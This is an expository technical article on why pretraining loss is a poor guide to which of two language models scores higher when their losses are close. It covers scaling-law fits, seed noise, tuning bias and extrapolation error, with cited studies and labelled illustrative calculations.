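# Why pretraining loss predicts downstream accuracy poorly when models' losses are close

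## How pretraining loss is turned into a predicted test score

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build such a model mainly by pretraining, in which they run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining loss is the usual measure of how well the model does this. Most users care instead about abilities such as answering questions correctly or writing working code, which developers measure with separate tests called downstream tasks.

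Loss predicts test scores fairly well across models whose losses differ a lot. But when two models' losses are within a few hundredths of each other, a developer often cannot tell from the losses which model will score higher.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A developer computes the loss on held-out text, which was not in the training data. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

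Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303. They add up to 4.605, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.151 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 3.16, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss always rank models in the same order, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

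A model whose loss is 0.02 nats lower than another's assigns the correct token about 2% more probability on (geometric) average, for example, 0.306 instead of 0.300.

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Suppose the four tokens above take up 16 bytes of text. Another model might cut the same 16 bytes into five tokens and give the whole text the same probability. Its loss would be lower, at 0.921 nats per token, even though it predicted the text no better. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss in bits (logarithms to base 2) by the length of the text in bytes, which gives 0.415 for both models.

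### Forecasting the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, amount of data or computing power. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the losses of models they have already trained.

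E is the irreducible loss, the value that loss approaches as model size and data grow without limit. It is meant to capture the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) call everything above E the reducible loss. They tie E to the text on which loss is measured, so a different validation text has a different E.

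Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69 nats. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published figure, refitted the law and got 1.82. With their constants the formula can be worked through for Chinchilla, the model of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results:

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats

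About 92% of the predicted loss is the irreducible part. Doubling the number of parameters while keeping the data the same lowers the middle term to 0.0640 and the predicted loss to 1.9564. The larger model takes about twice as much compute to train, but its predicted loss is less than 0.02 nats lower.

The formula therefore predicts that serious design choices at large scale will give close losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes the limit of this trend. With enough computing power, the predicted loss levels off at E, every split between model size and data works equally well, and extrapolating the law no longer helps anyone choose a split.

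### From the loss to a score

Researchers commonly forecast test scores with two-step prediction, which first estimates loss from training compute and then converts that loss into an expected score. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually approximated as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass through the network and about four in the backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters.

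Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used a simple version to compare 25 data recipes, a data recipe being a particular choice, filtering and mixture of pretraining text. Their first step is

L(C) = A/C^α + E

A and α are fitted afresh here and differ from the constants in the longer law. One variable is enough because every model in the project trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so that the amount of compute settles both the size of the model and the amount of text. The second step is a logistic curve:

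Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This is an S-shaped curve. If a is positive, k must be negative for accuracy to rise as loss falls. Then b is the score of a very weak model, which on a multiple-choice test is close to the score from guessing, and a + b is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and the size of k sets how steep the curve is there.

The method comes from *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* by Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024). They explain the S shape by noting that a weak model has high loss and guesses, while a strong model has low loss and a score that levels off near 100%. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion. Training all the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large ones,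 and the forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four of eight tests.

Scores fluctuated from one checkpoint (a saved state of a training run) to the next, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted the second curve to averages over five checkpoints at a time and discarded the first tenth of each run. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because some fits went wrong without it.

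The intermediate loss in the chain need not be loss on general text. Bhagia and colleagues mostly used what they call task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer to a test question, in bits per byte. This is closer to the test, since in their format the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss, calculated the same way for each option. But task loss differs from pretraining loss, and predicting accuracy well from one does not guarantee predicting it well from the other. The choice of intermediate loss is also less clear when a test has no fixed list of answers, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out for code that has to run correctly.

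Gadre and colleagues stayed with loss on general text and used a different second curve, in which the average error over 17 tests falls exponentially as loss falls:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are again fitted constants. The paper found averages over many tests easier to predict than single tests, and it makes the claim only for models that share the same training data.

The method rests on assumptions that are easy to miss, whichever curve a developer picks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) names two for the logistic version: that a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every test, and that the curve linking loss to score is logistic. Both can be somewhat wrong and the forecast will still look good over a wide range of losses, because the curve only has to follow the overall rise from chance to high accuracy.

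### Two uses of a forecast

Developers forecast results because, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, it is usually feasible to train the largest models only once, so they have to choose the model's size and the amount of text beforehand. Small experiments are also expensive. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, experiments now cost more than the final training run. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe scaling laws as shaping both the architecture of frontier models and how compute is divided.

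A developer can use a forecast to estimate the score one planned model will reach, which helps decide whether the model is worth building, or to predict which of two options, such as two data recipes or two network designs, will turn out better. Comparisons between companies are of the second kind. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers, which means using loss to rank models.

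Forecasting a score and choosing the better of two options need different measures of success. Prediction error is the difference between the forecast score and the observed one, given either in percentage points (absolute error) or as a fraction of the observed score (relative error). Decision accuracy, which Magnusson and colleagues introduced for data recipes, is the share of pairs for which a method correctly identifies the better option. With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

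A low prediction error does not guarantee a correct decision. Take two invented models, X and Y:

| | Model X | Model Y | Forecast winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 62.5% | 60.5% | (X is better) |
| Forecast by method 1 | 61.0% | 62.0% | Y |
| Forecast by method 2 | 52.5% | 50.5% | X |

Method 1's forecasts lead to the wrong choice even though each is off by only 1.5 points, because the errors are in opposite directions. Method 2's forecasts are each off by ten points, but the errors are the same for both models and cancel in the comparison, so the choice is right. The difference between the two errors is what matters when choosing a model. If a developer knows only that each forecast is within two points of the true score, the predicted order is certain to be right only when the true scores are more than four points apart.

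Decision accuracy gives picking the worse of two models the same weight whether their scores are a tenth of a point apart or ten points apart, even though the mistake hardly matters in the first case.

### What happens as the gap closes

The loss gap is the difference in loss between two models measured on the same text. When the gap is small, the expected difference in score is roughly the gap multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve. For example, an invented four-option test might have b = 0.25, a = 0.75 and k = −4. At the steepest point of its curve, a gap of 0.1 nats corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about 7.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.01 nats to about 0.75 points. One nat above the midpoint, where the model is still nearly guessing, a gap of 0.01 nats corresponds to only about 0.05 points.

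The expected difference in scores therefore shrinks with the loss gap, but other sources of variation remain. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, end up with different scores. Magnusson and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 2 points between such runs for some recipes. If the two models' scores instead varied independently and normally, each with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the difference between them would still have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, however close the losses were.

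| Loss gap (nats) | Expected difference (points) | Random variation in the difference (points) | Variation divided by expected difference | Chance that the worse model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | almost 0% |
| 0.03 | 2.25 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 0.003 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44% |

These numbers are only as good as the invented curve behind them, but they show that "errors grow when losses are close" can mean three things. It can mean that the errors get larger in points, which doesn't happen in this example (third column). It can also mean that they get larger relative to the gap (fourth column), or that more pairs end up in the wrong order (last column), which is what matters to somebody choosing between two models. A forecast can get much worse in the last two senses while its error in points stays the same.

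Random variation is only one possible reason that loss predicts accuracy poorly, and researchers have defended three views. Lourie and colleagues hold that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their losses are equal. This is the loss-capability correspondence, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. On this view, the predictions start to fail when the models being compared were trained on different text.

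A second explanation is noise. On this view, a small loss gap reflects a real difference in ability, but the test is too imprecise to show it. For the test to show a difference, according to Magnusson and colleagues, the gap between two recipes has to exceed the combined run-to-run variation of both.

The remaining view is that loss omits information that affects test scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. More training runs and longer tests would reduce noise, but they would not supply information missing from the average loss.

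## The view that loss is enough when the training data are held fixed

According to the loss-capability correspondence, models trained on the same data all lie on a single curve linking loss to score on each test, whatever their size or design. On this view, any scatter around the curve is measurement noise. If accuracy also rises steadily as loss falls, the model with the lower loss is better at the test, however small the gap in loss.

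If this view is right, loss is a better guide to ability than test scores. A developer can average the loss over many millions of tokens, while a typical test has at most a few thousand questions. If loss and test scores ranked two models differently, the developer should rely on the loss.

Something like this is plausible because training pushes every model to minimize the same quantity on the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLMs on the Line* that quite different designs may learn very similar representations as a result, but they leave open whether this happens.

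### The argument from cost

Lourie and colleagues use the correspondence to choose between model designs. In their account, the training data determine the curve for each ability, the loss determines a point on that curve, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to get there. A design with a better scaling law needs less compute to reach any given loss, so it also needs less compute to reach any ability that the data can produce.

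The developer doesn't have to forecast the abilities. Lourie and Cho found earlier that as few as 39% of tests scale reliably, and Lourie and colleagues accept that the curve for a given test may be noisy, or may even turn downward as loss improves. The argument still holds. If accuracy on some test peaks at a loss of 2.5 nats and then declines, a developer with the more efficient design can stop training there and will have paid less to reach that loss.

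Closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. Gadre and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models trained on the open dataset RedPajama. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, their law gives a loss of about 2.46 nats. Lowering that by 0.01 nats takes about 13% more compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. A design with a loss 0.01 nats lower at this size, and a law of the same shape, would therefore reach 2.46 nats with about 11% less compute.

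However, the argument ranks designs by the compute they need to reach a given loss, not finished models by their scores. In the example where test scores peak at a loss of 2.5 nats, a finished model at 2.4 nats would score lower than one at 2.5, even if its design were better in every respect. Inferring a higher score from a lower loss also requires assuming that scores keep rising as loss falls. The argument further assumes that one design has the better scaling law at the developer's target loss, but extrapolated laws can cross.

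### Early evidence: average error and loss thresholds

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets: RedPajama, C4 (filtered English web pages) and RefinedWeb (also filtered web pages). They used between 5 and 640 training tokens per parameter, so some small models were trained for a long time and some larger ones only briefly. They measured loss on held-out C4 text and averaged results over 17 tests, chosen because at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance on each by 10 percentage points.

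The researchers fitted their exponential curve separately for each training dataset, using models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used the curves to forecast the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The relative error of the forecast was 0.05% for RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb.

Individual tests were much less regular. The forecasts for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, were off by 80% for the C4 model and 82% for the RefinedWeb model. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the errors were 29% and 26%. When Gadre and colleagues plotted all 46 tests they had run, some followed an exponential curve, others jumped like a step, and a few stayed near chance throughout. These misses are not strong evidence against the correspondence, because a curve of the wrong shape can produce a bad forecast even if two models with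 equal loss have equal scores. But they do show that we can infer little from the smooth average about how regular any one test is, since deviations on different tests can cancel.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that transformers with the same pretraining loss performed the same on various tests, even when they differed in size and in the amount of training data. All the models used the same text collection, tokenizer and architecture (the network's basic design).

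Du and colleagues also used loss, rather than model size, to define emergent abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Du and colleagues found that, on certain tests, performance improves only once the loss falls below a specific threshold. The threshold also appeared with continuous metrics, so it was not just a result of marking each answer as right or wrong.

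Thresholds are consistent with the idea that models with equal loss have equal ability, but they are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that the model with lower loss always performs better. Two models whose losses are both above the threshold will score about the same, however much their losses differ.

### Which changes shift the curve

Du and colleagues kept the tokenizer and architecture the same, which left open whether the correspondence needed this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied these and several other factors, using over 6,000 checkpoints. They compared two losses of the same model: its loss on general held-out text, and its test loss, which is its loss on the correct answers to test questions. They found that the two were related by a shifted power law:

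L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are constants. For each configuration, the researchers collected 200 to 800 checkpoints from models with different sizes and random seeds. They estimated the two irreducible losses from ordinary scaling laws and then fitted K and κ.

Next they looked at whether changing one part of the setup produced models that fell on the old curve or formed a new one. Only a new curve meant that the change affected how loss on general text translated into test loss.

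| What changed | Examples | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | Large shift |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate and its schedule, weight decay | Negligible |

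The most surprising result is that Mamba and Llama models trained on the same text had nearly the same curve, despite their different architectures. Llama and GPT are transformers, which can directly access every earlier token in their context. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size.

One possible exception was a group of publicly released models that deviated noticeably from the curves of the models Mayilvahanan and colleagues had trained. The released models used weight tying, in which the layer that takes in tokens and the layer that predicts them share one set of parameters. The researchers thought this might explain the difference but didn't test it. They also cite work on a training method that gradually adds layers to a smaller model and changes how perplexity translates into accuracy. The finding is therefore better supported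 for conventional ways of training than for unusual ones.

The study is also limited because it measured test loss, not accuracy. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, yet its test loss followed the power law as well there as on other tests. A model can give the correct answer more probability without picking it more often, if the wrong answers gain probability too. Two models with the same test loss can therefore differ in accuracy.

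### Two checks from 2026

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) mainly studied how to use extra compute when fresh text runs out, but they also measured accuracy. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of the Dolma-3 text collection. Some models trained on each document once, others trained on the same documents up to 64 times, and a third group also trained on a small language model's paraphrases of documents as questions, tables and similar formats.

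Qin and colleagues then plotted test results against loss on held-out Dolma-3 text, in bits per byte. One plot showed mean accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and the reading test SQuAD. Another covered tests too hard for models this small, such as writing code, and used the bits per byte of the correct response instead of accuracy. In both plots the runs fell on a single curve, and the same was true of each test separately. They conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that once you know a model's loss, knowing how it was trained doesn't help you predict its ability.

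This result strongly supports a shared curve, though it somewhat stretches the condition that the data be held fixed, because paraphrased text differs from the original. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, however, found a slight shift between models trained on The Pile and models trained on a deduplicated version of it. The two results may be compatible, because repeating a whole collection leaves the proportions of its contents unchanged, while removing duplicates gives less weight to whatever people had copied most often. The paraphrasing result is harder to reconcile with theirs, since paraphrasing changes the style of the text, although every paraphrase came from a document already in the collection.

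Lourie and colleagues ran their check while comparing two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. Post-norm designs put these layers after the step that adds a block's output to its input, and pre-norm designs put them before the block. The researchers wanted to choose between the designs by loss alone, which makes sense only if loss relates to ability in the same way for both.

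They trained about 1,500 configurations of the two designs on FineWeb-Edu, at roughly 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. They then plotted accuracy against pretraining loss on ARC-Easy and several other tests on which such small models can beat chance. Both designs followed the same trend, so it was reasonable to compare the designs by loss. Pre-norm did better across the sizes they tested.

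The check is worth copying, because running a few tests takes far less compute than pretraining. But the paper had already adopted the assumption it was checking, and the models were tiny by current standards. In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues also describe the correspondence more loosely, saying that models with the same loss have a *similar distribution* of abilities, which allows individual models with equal loss to differ.

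### When the training data change

Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to research that improves the model while the data stay the same, because the correspondence between loss and downstream accuracy does not hold when the data change.

The models that Gadre and colleagues trained on C4 show how badly a comparison can mislead. The values below come from their published fits, with loss always measured on C4 text. The first two columns of numbers are forecasts for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens.

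| Training data | Forecast loss (nats) | Forecast average error | Average error at a loss of 2.50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.29 | 48% | 53.6% |
| RedPajama | 2.46 | 48% | 48.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.42 | 46% | 48.8% |

The C4 model has the lowest loss by more than 0.1 nats, but its average error is no lower than the others'. At equal loss, models trained on C4 have an average error about five percentage points higher than models trained on RedPajama. A C4 model needs a loss of about 2.31 nats to match the error of a RedPajama model at 2.50 nats.

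This is likely because a model trained on C4 gets good at predicting C4 text in particular, including wording and formatting that no test measures. Gadre and colleagues warn that using a single loss to compare models trained on different data can be misleading, and they recommend fitting a separate curve for each dataset.

Averaging the loss over several kinds of text doesn't solve the problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report losses on five text collections for two Mamba models of the same size, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4. The C4 model had a slightly lower average loss on the text collections, 3.61 against 3.63, but a much higher average loss on downstream tests, 4.75 against 3.88. Most of the difference on the tests came from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

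### Does a shared curve preserve order when the gap is small?

When models are trained on the same data, there is good evidence that their loss and downstream accuracy follow a shared curve. There is weaker support for the claim that the model with lower loss will be more accurate however small the gap, because points can lie very close to a curve over a wide range while neighboring points are in the wrong order.

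In the fits by Gadre and colleagues, a change of 0.01 nats in loss corresponds to about 0.27 percentage points of average error for their 6.9-billion-parameter RedPajama model. Suppose that each model's true average error departs independently from the curve, with a standard deviation of half a point. If the models' average errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the curve still explains 99.6% of the variation and would look nearly perfect on a plot. Yet for two models 0.01 nats apart, the one with the lower loss would be worse about 35% of the time. At a gap of 0.1 nats, this would almost never happen.

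The half point is invented, so the conclusion depends on how much scatter the studies found. Qin and colleagues show their single curve only in plots and don't give a number for the scatter around it. Their scaling law gives a loss of about 6.8 nats for a model with 14 million parameters and 280 million tokens, and about 2.5 nats for one with 600 million parameters and 30 billion tokens. On a plot 10 centimetres wide that covered this range, 0.01 nats would be about a quarter of a millimetre. Nobody could see from such a plot whether two models 0.01 nats apart were in the right order.

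Some of Gadre and colleagues' results favour the view. Their forecasts for the large C4 and RedPajama models missed the average error by less than 0.1 percentage points, equivalent to a loss difference of less than 0.01 nats. The RefinedWeb forecast missed by about 1.4 points, or 0.05 nats, and the forecast for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens missed by about 1.8 points, or 0.07 nats. These figures include errors in forecasting the loss, so they probably overstate the scatter around the curve. The researchers also ranked their nine largest models by predicted average error. The rank correlation with the actual order was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, so some models were out of order even in this small and varied group.

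The most direct evidence comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who compared six pairs of models after about 8 billion training tokens. Each pair had a Mamba model and a Llama model of nearly the same size, trained on the same text. Pretraining loss here is the loss on held-out text from the training dataset, and test loss is the average loss over five tests.

| Training data | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining loss, Mamba | Pretraining loss, Llama | Test loss, Mamba | Test loss, Llama |
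|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | about 420 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | about 420 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | about 420 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |
| FineWeb-Edu | about 365 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 4.18 | 4.36 |
| The Pile | about 365 | 2.83 | 2.82 | 4.93 | 5.02 |
| C4 | about 365 | 3.25 | 3.27 | 4.97 | 4.92 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues present these pairs as closely matched, which they are on the scale of the plots, but the test losses differ by 0.02 to 0.18 in the four pairs with equal pretraining loss. Going from the smaller to the larger FineWeb-Edu models lowers pretraining loss by 0.08 and test loss by about 0.3. At that ratio, a difference of 0.16 in test loss corresponds to about 0.04 in pretraining loss, four times the 0.01 gap in question.

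In the other two pairs, the pretraining losses differ by 0.01 and 0.02, and the model with the lower pretraining loss has the higher test loss in both. Two pairs are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but if the view were correct, the model with the lower pretraining loss would also have the lower test loss in these pairs.

Defenders of the view can reply that these reversals are noise, and that the model with the lower loss would do better given enough training runs and test questions. They may be right. To find out, researchers would have to train each design several times with different seeds and check whether the test results of two designs with equal pretraining loss differ by more than those of repeated runs of one design. The pre-norm and post-norm comparison can't test this, because Lourie and colleagues used the same random seeds throughout. If repeated runs of the same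 Llama model varied in test loss by 0.16, the FineWeb-Edu pairs would be no evidence against the view. If they varied by only 0.02, Mamba and Llama would differ in some way that the pretraining loss doesn't capture.

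## How errors build up in a loss forecast

Noise can explain the reversals between Mamba and Llama only if it is large enough. Some of this noise enters the loss before anyone tests the models. The problem is worse for planned models, because developers can only forecast their losses.

A loss forecast can be wrong for four reasons. The held-out text is a limited sample, the random seed slightly changes the final loss, the developer may have trained the small models with poor settings, and the fitted curve may be inaccurate when the developer extends it to larger models. When two models' losses differ by 0.01 nats, the text sample and the seed usually matter little, but poor settings and extrapolation can easily change which model looks better.

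### Errors in a measured loss

Suppose the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, and the held-out text has 10 million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the average loss would have a standard error of about 0.001 nats. (Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error would be somewhat larger.)

Most of this error cancels when a developer measures both models on the same text, because tokens with a high loss under one model usually have a high loss under the other. In an invented example where the two models' token losses have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference in mean loss is 0.0003 nats if the models share a text and 0.0013 nats if each is measured on a different sample.

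Seed noise does not cancel in this way. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) measured it in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, which compares ways to train with NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper but adds rounding error. They used two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with about 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion per token. They trained each model three times with the same recipe, on a trillion tokens per run.

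| Model | Largest gap in training loss | Largest gap in validation loss | Validation gap in nats, if the loss is 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.027% | 0.064% | 0.0013 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.0008 |

The largest gap among three normally distributed values averages about 1.7 standard deviations. A gap of 0.0013 nats therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 0.0008 nats for one run, and 0.0011 for the difference between two runs. Seed noise of that size would almost never reverse the order of two models whose true losses differ by 0.01 nats, but it would do so about one time in six if they differed by 0.001 nats.

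Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and much smaller models might vary more. On the other hand, this recipe rounds some numbers at random, which may add variation that ordinary 16-bit training doesn't have.

Agrusa and colleagues used the repeats to check that an improvement was not due to chance. Their new recipe brought the training loss closer to that of 16-bit training, by 0.24 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one. At a loss of 2 nats, these improvements would be about 0.005 and 0.007 nats. So a developer who finishes both runs can detect a real difference in loss of less than 0.01 nats.

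Predicting the difference from shorter runs is harder. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on.

### Poorly tuned small models

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). A scaling law is meant to describe the lowest loss that a model of each size can reach, but a developer only sees the lowest loss among the settings tried. Apart from seed noise, this observed loss can be higher than the lowest reachable loss but never below it, and repeating the same runs with new seeds would not correct the error.

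Lourie and colleagues tested how much this matters, using models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They set seven hyperparameters at random, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes. They fitted scaling laws to models with up to 34 million parameters, used the 67-million and 134-million models to guide their choices, and kept the 268-million model for the final test. Then they checked how a smaller search would have affected the results.

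| Configurations per size | What the fit showed |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | A law only partly visible, with too much noise for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolated weakly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Tuning separately for each amount of training data halved the squared error on the test model, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the error by 98%. A rough law was visible even without these refinements, but not with only four configurations per size.

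Small models need a larger search because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size, and a 73% chance at the larger size. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes sixteen tries.

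Even a search that meets that standard is far too imprecise for comparing models with close losses. If tokens average four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, which is 28 times a loss gap of 0.01 nats.

How quickly random search reduces the remaining excess loss depends on what Lourie and colleagues call the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss. If seed noise is negligible, the excess loss left after M random tries shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). Four times as many tries would therefore halve the excess if γ = 4 and cut it to a sixteenth if γ = 1. Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls towards one as models grow, so the same number of tries leaves less excess loss in larger models.

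Poor tuning raises the losses of the smallest models most, so the fitted curve falls too steeply and the forecast for a large model comes out too low. When a developer compares two designs, much of this bias may cancel if they are equally hard to tune, but the comparison can be wrong if one is harder.

### Extending the curve beyond the data

Extensive tuning does not remove the error. The best-tuned law in the study had a mean squared error of 0.000020 on the 268-million-parameter model, or a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. At four characters per token, that is about 0.012 nats per token, slightly more than the gap in question. This model was only eight times as large as the largest one used to fit the law.

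Errors grow with distance because the forecast depends heavily on the smallest and largest models in the fit. Lourie and colleagues work this out for the simple case in which the irreducible loss is already known. The scaling law is then a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured points. With four sizes, each double the last, their formula gives these effects:

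| Model whose reducible loss is 1% too high | Change in the forecast at 268 million parameters | Change in the forecast at 69 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | −1.1% | −3.5% |
| 8 million | −0.2% | −1.0% |
| 17 million | +0.7% | +1.5% |
| 34 million | +1.6% | +4.0% |

The developer must also estimate the irreducible loss, and small models provide little information about it. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws, each to an independent sample with 128 runs at each of the four small sizes. The laws gave similar predictions near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

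Two invented laws show how this can happen. Both have the form L = E + A·n^(−α), where n is the model's size divided by 4 million and training data grows with the model. One has E = 1.6, A = 2.4 and α = 0.25, and the other has E = 1.9, A = 2.1 and α ≈ 0.299.

| Parameters | Loss if E = 1.6 (nats) | Loss if E = 1.9 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| 8 million | 3.618 | 3.607 |
| 17 million | 3.297 | 3.287 |
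| 34 million | 3.027 | 3.027 |
| 268 million | 2.449 | 2.505 |
| 69 billion | 1.812 | 2.015 |

Up to 34 million parameters, the two laws' predictions never differ by much more than 0.01 nats, so small errors in tuning could make either law fit better. The difference grows to 0.06 nats at 268 million parameters and 0.20 nats at 69 billion.

A developer who extends two designs' laws far enough ends up comparing two estimates of irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues warn that these estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. They trust the laws much more near the data, and advise against simply picking the design with the lowest extrapolated loss.

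### A winner that depends on an assumption

Lourie and colleagues give a real example of this problem. They compared pre-norm and post-norm transformers to see whether researchers could have chosen between them using small models. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is clearest in deep models, which are expensive to train.

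They fitted the laws at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. At the two smaller sizes, they tried about four times as many configurations of post-norm as of pre-norm, because post-norm was harder to tune. At 134 million, they tried 128 configurations of each design. The whole experiment used about as much compute as four or five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

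Pre-norm had the lower loss over the sizes they tested, but the long-range forecast depended on how they fitted the laws. When each design had its own irreducible loss, the post-norm curve fell below the pre-norm curve at sizes beyond those tested. When both designs shared one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both fits predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well, so that check could not show which long-range forecast was more reliable.

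If the irreducible loss is the loss of an ideal predictor, as Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it, then it depends only on the text and should be the same for both designs. But a fitted constant may also include loss caused by the limits of a particular design, in which case the two values could differ.

Poor tuning might also have produced the crossing. Lourie and colleagues say the post-norm law could still have improved with more tuning. If the smallest post-norm models were the furthest from their best losses, the post-norm curve would look too steep and seem to overtake pre-norm at larger scales.

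The researchers preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune, had lower loss near the measured scales, and still had lower predicted loss when the fits shared an irreducible loss. The choice is reasonable and matches current practice, but the researchers had to weigh several kinds of evidence because the extrapolated losses alone did not show which option was better.

### How often the forecast order is right

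The following example is illustrative. Suppose model X will have a loss 0.01 nats lower than model Y, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The error in the forecast difference is then

√(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028 nats

The true gap is about 0.35 of this standard deviation, so the forecast puts X ahead about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecast would be right about 86% of the time if the true gap were 0.03 nats, and almost always if it were 0.1 nats.

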